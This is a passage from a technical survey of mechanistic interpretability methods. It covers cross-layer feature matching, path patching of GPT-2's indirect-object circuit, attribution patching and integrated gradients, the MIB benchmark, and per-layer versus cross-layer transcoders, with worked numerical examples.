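Another approach keeps a separate dictionary for each layer but trains neighbouring dictionaries to fit together. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) does this in two phases. The first phase trains each layer's features to predict the stream one layer later, with 64 active features per token. The second phase cuts this to 32 and works backward from the output.

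The last layer's features learn to reproduce the model's probabilities for the next token. Kaneko and colleagues then freeze them and train the layer before, and so on down to the first. At layer $\ell$, the active features $z_\ell$ predict the next stream, and the frozen encoder of the next layer converts that prediction into features:

$$\hat h_{\ell+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}, \qquad \hat z_{\ell+1} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell+1} \hat h_{\ell+1} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell+1}\big).$$

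TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises $\lVert \hat z_{\ell+1} - z_{\ell+1} \rVert^2$, where $z_{\ell+1}$ comes from the real stream. Working forward instead of backward gave weaker steering on all eight models in the study.

The product $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell+1} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}$ contains the virtual weights between the two sets of features, so a researcher can look up any feature's strongest successors. The table compares the method on GPT-2 Large with an ordinary SAE and with an SAE that uses TopK, as Sparse-to-Sparse does. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

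| Measure | Ordinary SAE | TopK SAE | Sparse-to-Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a feature's total link strength in its five strongest links | 0.231 | 0.272 | 0.545 |
| Variation in the next layer's feature scores that this layer's scores predict ($R^2$) | 0.313 | 0.335 | 0.600 |
| KL divergence from the original output when features stand in for the stream (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.081 | 0.046 |
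| Increase in that divergence after removing the strongest features | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.229 |
| Change in the probability of positive sentiment under steering | 0.146 | 0.162 | 0.197 |

Kaneko and colleagues point out that the first two measures overlap with the training objective. The extra training pass does not explain the gain, because a control that had the same second pass but kept predicting the dense stream reached only 0.314 and 0.374 on those measures. On the output measures, much of the advantage disappears against end-to-end SAEs, which train directly on the model's output. Their divergence on GPT-2 Large was 0.049, almost as low as Sparse-to-Sparse's, but their links were much less concentrated, at 0.327.

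Further controls show that the correspondence scores can be misleading. When Kaneko and colleagues used the unchanged stream as the prediction for the next layer, $R^2$ already averaged 0.323 over the eight models. They also trained a map directly from one layer's features to the next, bypassing the stream, which gave the most concentrated links (0.766) but an $R^2$ of only 0.309. Forcing all layers to share one encoder, and therefore one feature numbering, gave less concentrated links than separate SAEs did.

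Even with Sparse-to-Sparse training, following only each feature's strongest successor leaves out a lot. In one example, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" continues from layer 14 to layer 17, and the strongest successor accounts for 31%, 29% and 27% of the link strength at the three steps. Other features split, merge or fade. One language model described 50 features and their strongest successors, and a second compared the descriptions and classified 72% of the pairs as the same concept. The rate was 48% for end-to-end SAEs and 2% for random pairs.

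### Does a match show a cause?

Two features can match perfectly without either causing the other. If layers 3 and 10 each compute part of "Copenhagen" and write it along the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the earlier feature predicts the later one without error, even though layer 10 computes its part independently of layer 3's. A feature can also cause one that it doesn't resemble. In the multi-step circuit from Dallas to Austin, "Texas" produces "Austin", but their directions may be perpendicular. Cosine matching therefore suits features that persist across layers, but tends to miss the steps where a model computes something new.

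Three of these studies also intervened on features, but two of them measured the effect on the model's output rather than on the matched feature. When Shi and colleagues fixed an "Olympics" feature at a high value, the model wrote about the Olympics whatever the question. Kaneko and colleagues showed that removing the strongest Sparse-to-Sparse features changes the output more than removing other active features of matched magnitude (0.229 against 0.151 on GPT-2 Large). When the overall change in output was held equal across methods, their method also had the largest steering effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. Neither study reports whether removing a feature at one layer switches off the matched feature at the next.

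Laptev and colleagues used their chains of matched features to steer Gemma. They started from ten features about scientific concepts, gave the model a prompt about theoretical physics, and tried to keep it from continuing on that subject. GPT-4o mini rated the continuations of up to 96 tokens for topic and coherence. Suppressing matched features at every layer up to a chosen one worked better than at a single layer, and both worked better than suppressing only the original ten.

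Laptev and colleagues also steered text toward four themes, including weddings and religion, starting from features at layer 12. Steering at several layers usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. In a smaller test on research methodology, the best results came from features at layer 5, although all ten starting features were at layer 12 or later. They had not properly tuned the steering strengths in that test.

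The chains may also explain side effects of steering. Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying a "London" feature at layer 12 made the model write about fashion and design. Laptev and colleagues traced this feature back and found fashion-related matches in earlier layers. This fits the side effect, but they made the connection afterwards and did not test it by removing the fashion features.

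They tested individual links in a separate experiment at layers 6, 12 and 18. They subtracted $a\,v$, the matched predecessor's activation times its direction, from the stream or from the module's output and checked whether the target feature switched off. Removing the best match switched it off far more often than removing one chosen at random from the five best. When a target had active predecessors in more than one place, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. In many cases the target was about as likely to stay on with no matched predecessor active as to switch off, so some of its causes were not among the matches.

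The successful removals are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the predecessor and the target point in similar directions. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, subtracting two units of the predecessor removes 1.8 units along the target's direction. The target may then switch off simply because the stream contains less of it, which confirms that the stream was carrying the feature but is little evidence about any computation between the layers.

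## How is information flow traced in the original model?

Researchers can test whether one part of a model feeds another by intervening on connections in the original model, without training a substitute for its MLPs. They first did this with whole attention heads and later with individual features.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

Ordinary patching replaces a head's output everywhere, so it measures the combined effect of every path from that head to the prediction. Path patching replaces the output only along chosen paths. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference directly and another 1 by changing where a later head attends. Patching the head everywhere lowers the difference by 3, while patching only its direct path lowers it by 2, because the later head still receives the original output.

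*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John got to the park, John handed a ball to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable.

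They also ran the model on a version of each sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name repeated. To patch the path from one head to a receiver, they ran the original sentence but gave the receiver the input it would have had if that head's output had come from the three-name version. They held the other heads in between at their original outputs to block effects through them, and let everything after the receiver run normally. They started with the logits as the receiver and worked backward, patching the paths into the heads they had just found.

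| Receiver | Heads with a large effect | What these heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Three name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Queries of the name movers | Four S-inhibition heads | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from the first |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads | Mark at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
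| Keys of the induction heads | Two previous-token heads | Tag the word after the first "John" |

The circuit thus contains composition through queries, values and keys. Wang and colleagues checked the roles separately. For example, when they applied the name movers' OV circuits to the residual stream at a name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the direct paths of two other heads raised the logit difference, which indicates that these heads worked against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

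The full circuit has 26 heads. Replacing the output of every other head with its average over three-name sentences preserved 87% of the model's logit difference. But removing all the name movers from the full model reduced the difference by only 5%, because backup heads that normally contribute little took over the copying.

Backup heads can make the main heads look unimportant. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary patching gives the name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. They then averaged over many runs in which they held various downstream components at their original values to stop them from compensating. This raised the name movers' effect to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

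The circuit also failed a stricter test. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. This held for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for counterexamples found subsets where the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also did not work out what these later MLPs contribute.

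The original study did not establish how the model represents the position of the first "John". Other researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on the model's attention outputs and found three important features in layer 5. These features respond to a repeated name differently depending on whether it first appeared before or after "and".

They confirmed this without using the SAEs. At the second "John", they replaced the outputs of two attention layers containing induction heads with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra filler text, but the same order around "and". About 93% of the logit difference remained, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When the replacement sentences differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", about 43% remained.

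The finding also changed the account of the S-inhibition heads, because one of them does more than suppress the repeated name. In sentences that begin "When John and Mary", it also raises the name movers' attention to the name after "and", which is the correct answer.

### Automatic search and its approximation

Wang and colleagues chose each set of paths by hand. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which automates the search. It treats every connection between two components as an edge in a graph. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), ACDC removes an edge if the model's score on the task stays within a chosen tolerance without it. The remaining edges form the circuit.

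Researchers often check the result by comparing it with a circuit found by hand, as *IBCircuit* (2026) does with the circuit Wang and colleagues found for the indirect-object task. This standard is imperfect because a method gets a lower score if it finds something Wang and colleagues missed.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, and the number of edges grows quickly with model size. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once. Let $a_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the original input $x$, $a'_u$ its output on the replacement input, $a_v$ the input of a later component $v$, and $m$ the logit difference. The estimated drop from patching the edge is

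$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\Big|_{x}.$$

The gradient on the right measures how fast $m$ changes as the input to $v$ changes. According to *RelP* (2025), the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

The formula assumes that $m$ keeps changing at the same rate all the way from $a_u$ to $a'_u$. Suppose instead that $m$ rises by 4 for each unit of activation up to 1 and then stays flat:

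$$m(a) = 4 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a).$$

If the activation is 2 on the original input and 0 on the replacement, patching lowers $m$ from 4 to 0. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 0 = 0. *Beyond Patching* (2026) identifies flat regions like this as a known cause of underestimates.

Integrated gradients address the problem by averaging the gradient along the way from the replacement value to the original one:

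$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{IG}} = (a-a')\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla m\big(a' + t(a-a')\big)\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradients at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 4, 4, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in the input gives the correct effect of 4. One version of the method interpolates the activations of each layer separately. A version that takes less compute interpolates only the input embeddings and lets the model compute everything else.

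For smooth functions, a Taylor expansion gives the size of the error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the change in activation as $\delta = a'-a$ and the true change in $m$ as

$$m(a+\delta)-m(a) = \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{a smaller remainder},$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $m$. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from nonlinear responses in the rest of the network, not from the component being patched. When they tried to correct the error using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, the resulting error exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

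They compute the second term for the whole network instead, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. They also compare its size with the first term's to flag estimates that need correcting. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, repeating the correction at five points along the path cut the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the same model. In the flat example above, a single correction at the starting point would still give zero, because the second derivative there is also zero.

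Even with integrated gradients, the approximation can miss much of what a direct search finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits with the same number of edges in four language models. The circuits ACDC found kept 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those found with integrated gradients kept 2 to 15%. The gradient-based circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful.

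### Tracing routes from a single run

Some methods need neither a replacement input nor a gradient. Information flow routes, introduced by Ferrando and Voita in 2024, score each component by how close its output is to the vector it helps to form. In the version that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested, the share of component $u$ in the input to $v$ is

$$\mathrm{imp}(u,v) = \frac{\max(\lVert a_v\rVert_1 - \lVert a_u-a_v\rVert_1,\,0)}{\sum_{u'}\max(\lVert a_v\rVert_1 - \lVert a_{u'}-a_v\rVert_1,\,0)},$$

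where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Suppose three components write (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 1). The numerators are 2, 1 and 0, so the shares are two thirds, one third and zero. Starting at the output and repeatedly following the largest shares gives a route back to the input.

The third component gets no credit, although it reduced the first coordinate from 4 to 3. The scores also don't show whether a component raises or lowers the answer's logit. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) points out that the method traces only the content a head copies, not the queries and keys that determine where it attends.

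Their own method, UNPACK, covers all three and extends to MLPs. It treats both parts of a layer as lookups of the form $\phi(S)\,U$. In attention, $S$ contains the scores between positions, $\phi$ is softmax, and $U$ contains the values. In an MLP, $S$ contains the inputs to the neurons, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $U$ contains each neuron's output weights. Because the residual stream is a sum, UNPACK can split $S$ into contributions from earlier components. For attention, it holds one side of the score fixed while splitting the other.

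UNPACK starts from each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit. It divides an attention head's credit among the positions the head read from, and an MLP's credit among its neurons. It then passes the credit to the earlier components that produced those scores or values, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

This division becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two earlier components contribute 3 and −2, dividing each by their sum gives shares of 3 and −2, so one unit of credit becomes much larger amounts. Chen and colleagues prevent this by never letting the divisor fall below 0.8 times the sum of absolute values. The divisor is then 4 instead of 1, and the shares become 0.75 and −0.5, which no longer add up to 1.

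On GPT-2 small, the best version gave the correct name more credit than any other token on 97 of 100 indirect-object prompts. An otherwise identical version that traced only keys did so on 21. In Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the best version succeeded on every prompt.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a model that copies "Mary" will direct credit to "Mary". Chen and colleagues therefore also traced the credit for "John". The first "John" received 22.2% and the second only 7.3%, about as much as an unrelated name in the same place. This fits the account in which the second "John" causes the model to suppress that name.

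UNPACK also recovered the query, value and key connections that Wang and colleagues had found. In each case, the expected heads appeared in at least 95% of traces, with a median rank of third or better. But Chen and colleagues filtered the results by the type of connection they expected. Without this filter, early heads and MLPs can rank highly just because so many paths pass through them.

The method needs only one forward pass, but it then computes the contribution of every earlier component to every later layer. For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and $n$ tokens, this takes on the order of $L^2Hn$ score computations. Chen and colleagues expect to need further approximations for models above 10 billion parameters. They tested the tracing only on the indirect-object task. The tracing describes a single run and doesn't predict what an intervention would do.

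### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, compares many of these methods on the same tasks. These include indirect objects, arithmetic and school science questions, the harder of which form a set called ARC Challenge. To score a circuit $C$, they patch every edge outside it and compute

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

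where $N$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average logit difference as the model. They repeat this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The area between the resulting curve and 1 is called the circuit-model distance, and the table gives this distance for some of the methods (lower is better).

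| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients, interpolating inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
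| With integrated gradients, interpolating activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients with interpolated inputs did best on average, though not on every task. Information flow routes did much worse than the gradient methods, and on the indirect-object task with Llama, they did worse than random edges. The comparison did not include ACDC.

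Exact patching's poor result on Qwen is surprising, because the gradient methods only approximate exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. Exact patching also measures each edge separately, which can mislead when edges compensate for each other, as the backup name movers do. For the same reason, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

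A competition based on MIB led to some improvements. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report good results from averaging several methods' scores and from dropping edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Another entry scored whole paths instead of single edges, and its distance on the indirect-object task was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen.

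MIB's other measure, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of $f$. It rewards circuits that outperform the model, so a circuit with twice the model's logit difference scores higher than one that matches it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, reports beating the runner-up by 46 to 343% on every combination of model and task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the method's circuits substantially overshoot the model's performance on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They report that their own method comes closer to the original models' performance on MIB's public test data.

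### From heads to features

A single head can do several jobs, so a circuit made of heads may hide what information passes between them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues use SAE features as nodes, along with nodes for whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. They estimate each feature's effect on the output with attribution patching or integrated gradients. For an edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $v$, the first-order estimate is

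$$(u-u')\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

The three factors are the change in the earlier feature, its influence on the later one, and the later one's influence on the output.

Marks and colleagues tested whether such a circuit is useful for changing a model's behaviour. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers then removed the features in its circuit that they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features for gendered words. On balanced data, the classifier then relied much less on gender and identified professions more accurately. This is good evidence that they had identified the right features, but it doesn't test the edges between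 those features.

Researchers can compute the edges between attention layers without estimating effects on the output if they hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. Each attention feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. In the study of "and" in GPT-2 small, researchers used this to trace features recursively. They started with an active attention feature, found the token that contributed most to it, and split the residual stream at that token into SAE features. They then found which earlier attention features contributed to one of these, and repeated the steps from there. They could not trace the whole indirect-object circuit this way because their SAEs lost too much information in the first layer and several later ones.

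The recursion also stops whenever it reaches an MLP, because the influence of one feature on another through an MLP depends on the input. If $u$ has direction $d_u$ in the stream and $v$ reads the MLP's output along direction $e_v$, then

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial u} = e_v^\top W_2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1h+b_1)\big)\,W_1 d_u$$

when $v$ is active. For ReLU neurons, $\sigma'$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The link is therefore a sum over the neurons that happen to be on for this input.

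Suppose the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Texas}+\text{capital}-1.5)$ adds five units of "Austin" per unit of activation. If "Texas" and "capital" are both 1, the link from "Texas" to "Austin" is 5. If "capital" is absent, the neuron is off and the link is 0. Averaged over ten prompts about Texas, only one of which mentions a capital, the link is 0.5, which is wrong for all ten.

Even the value for a single prompt holds only for small changes. With both inputs at 1, the neuron adds 2.5 units of "Austin", so removing "Texas" lowers "Austin" by 2.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of 5. In a real MLP, a link between two features can run through thousands of such neurons, and a researcher has to work out which ones are on for each prompt.

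## How do transcoders expose connections between features?

The link between two SAE features through an MLP changes from prompt to prompt, because different neurons are on. A transcoder removes this difficulty by replacing the MLP itself. It reads the MLP's input, activates a few features from a large dictionary, and adds up their output vectors to predict what the MLP would have written to the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, worked out how to trace circuits this way. With $h$ for the MLP's input, their transcoder computes

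$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector $e_i$ of feature $i$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the stream. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, which is what the feature writes. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

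The first term measures how far the prediction is from the MLP's real output, and the second is the sparsity penalty that SAEs use. An SAE has nearly the same form but reconstructs its own input, so it describes what the activations contain but not what the MLP computes. Researchers usually train a separate transcoder, called a per-layer transcoder (PLT), for each MLP.

### A link that stays the same across prompts

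Transcoder features in different layers connect through virtual weights, just as neurons do. An earlier feature $i$ with activation $z_i$ contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same position. The dot product is the virtual weight, which stays fixed once training ends. Only the activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt.

Suppose a toy stream has coordinates for "Texas", "capital" and "Austin". An earlier feature has the decoder (2, 0, 0). A later feature has the encoder (1, 1, 0), a bias of −1.5 and the decoder (0, 0, 5). The virtual weight between the two features is 2.

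| Prompt mentions | Earlier feature's activation | "capital" in the stream | Contribution to the later feature's input | Later feature's activation | "Austin" written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Texan city and a capital | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A Texan city only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A capital only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier feature contributes 1 in both of the first two rows, whether or not the prompt mentions a capital. A researcher can now see the effect of context directly by checking whether the later feature is active.

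Dunefsky and colleagues also count contributions that attention heads carry from other positions, treating the attention weights as fixed. To build a circuit, they start from one feature, find its largest contributors, and repeat the search for each of those.

Researchers can compute a token's direct effect on a feature from the weights alone, by multiplying the token's embedding by the feature's encoder vector. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

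To test whether such connections carry information, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a later feature responds to without reading any text that activates it. They traced its inputs to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, and guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which fit their guess.

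Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as SAE features. When Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 of each from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. At a given sparsity, replacing an MLP's output with a transcoder's prediction harmed the model's predictions no more than replacing it with an SAE's reconstruction. However, the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

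The main case study used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 small must continue with a number above 37. Earlier work had found that the layer 10 MLP is important for this task. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. The features fired on years in certain ranges and raised the logits of later years. But the transcoder never matched the full model, and adding the 24th-ranked feature sharply reduced its performance.

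### Letting one feature write to many layers

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025 lets a feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big).$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of all layers so far write there:

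$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k.$$

In a model with 18 MLPs, a feature at layer 3 has one encoder vector and 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18. Training all the layers together minimises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

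where $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output and $N$ is the number of features per layer. The first sum penalises errors at every layer, so a CLT cannot do well by matching only the model's final output. The second is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight against reconstruction.

In the penalty, $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's decoder vectors. For example, if a feature writes (3, 4) at one layer and (0, 12) at the next, the concatenated vector is (3, 4, 0, 12), which has length 13. Without this factor, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, lowering the penalty without changing the predictions.

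The tanh function rises almost in a straight line near zero and then flattens just below 1, with $c$ controlling how soon it flattens. Doubling its input from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the penalty, while going from 3 to 6 adds only about 0.005. For strongly active features, the penalty is therefore close to a count of how many are active, whereas the sum of activations in the per-layer loss keeps growing with their strength.

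A strongly active feature that writes to seven layers adds about as much to the sparsity penalty as one that writes to a single layer, while seven separate features add about seven times as much. The penalty therefore favors representing a persistent feature only once in a CLT, but it can also favor skipping steps that the model really takes.

The link between two CLT features is still a fixed product. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, the virtual weight is

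$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,k}\Big)\cdot e_t,$$

where $d_s^{\,k}$ is what the source writes at layer $k$. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes (1, 0) at layer 1, (0.5, 0.5) at layer 2 and (0, 2) at layer 3. A layer 3 feature with the encoder (1, 1) receives (1.5, 0.5) · (1, 1) = 2. The sum omits what the source writes at layer 3 because the target reads the stream before the layer 3 MLP adds its output.

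### How well the replacements perform

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. Larger CLTs generally did better, and the table shows the largest for each model. A reconstruction error of 0% would mean the CLT predicted every MLP output perfectly.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
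| 18-layer model | 10 million | about 3 billion | about 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

On a typical token, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active, so it is practical to examine the active ones. But by this measure, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Haiku does not capture about a fifth of the MLPs' output.

Errors can also build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by replacing all the MLPs at once and running the resulting model on its own, with attention working as usual. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but here it read a stream that contained its own earlier errors. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

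Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts from a random sample of text, keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The confidence limit removes easy continuations, which probably lowers the rate of agreement between the two models. Requiring a correct prediction probably raises it, because this removes many tokens on which the original model was unsure. The 50% figure therefore isn't the rate of agreement on ordinary text.

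Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) matched the original model more often than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same total number of features. They also reconstructed the MLP outputs better at a given sparsity and scored higher on automated measures of interpretability. A CLT takes more compute to train than PLTs with the same number of features, but even with equal training compute it did better on some measures and about as well on the others.

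The advantage may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two in an image model and found very similar accuracy when either one replaced its MLPs. Both worked well in late layers but much worse when they replaced every layer at every position in the image. The study used CLTs for further analysis because they show explicitly what each layer contributes to later ones.

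### Why the Copenhagen chain collapses

The seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that PLTs produce on "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" may come from how models keep information readable. In many models, the residual stream's length grows exponentially from layer to layer. Layer normalisation divides by that length, so a feature of constant strength gradually fades.

If the stream grows by 10% per layer, it is about five times as long after 17 layers, and an unchanged feature reaches the next component at a fifth of its original strength. To prevent this, the layers in between have to write more of it. Heimersheim and Turner observed this growth in several families of models and suggested that it lets a model make room for new information without deleting the old. Ameisen and colleagues later saw the same growth in their 18-layer model.

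PLTs need a new Copenhagen feature at every layer that adds to the signal, and each one becomes a step in the traced path. A CLT can represent all these additions with layer 1 features that write to the later layers. This also makes the trace less likely to break, because a researcher using PLTs can't follow the path back past a layer whose PLT lacks the relevant feature.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference by averaging the number of steps from the input tokens to the output, weighting each path by its influence. If half the influence travelled along one-step paths and half along three-step paths, the average would be 2. For a capital-city analogy, the average was 3.7 with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT, each with 10 million features in total.

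### Whether neurons would do as well

Transcoders would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons gave equally clear circuits, so Ameisen and colleagues used neurons as a baseline. They set every neuron below a chosen activation threshold to zero, since strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. Across a range of thresholds, both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability.

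Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October, argue that neurons deserve more credit. They studied models with gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, $u$ and $g$, after passing $g$ through a nonlinear function. When $g$ is large, the activation is approximately

$$gu = \tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\big].$$

A strong positive activation therefore requires a large $u+g$, and a strong negative one requires a large difference between $u$ and $g$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the positive and negative cases as two separate features, each with its own encoder vector, and keep only the most active features on each token. The connection between two neurons is then also a decoder vector times an encoder vector.

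On Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons alone reconstructed the MLP outputs very poorly, as in the earlier baseline. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the result. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the map was trained directly to match the output probabilities and transcoders usually aren't.

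Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder are both similar in direction to those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features were rare in early layers but accounted for a large share of feature activations in late layers, including 58% in Gemma 3 1B and 83% in Gemma 3 27B.

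The other features were much less stable. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts, had only about 22,000 features in common, and nearly half of these were neuron features. The transcoder also responded differently from the MLP to small changes in the input. The cosine between the two responses was only about 0.3, and it fell to about 0.05 without the neuron features, so those features accounted for almost all of the agreement. These results suggest that some links between transcoder features may not be connections in the original model.

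Transcoders still separate some meanings that neurons mix. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in its top example, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features, but they became harder to interpret across their full range.

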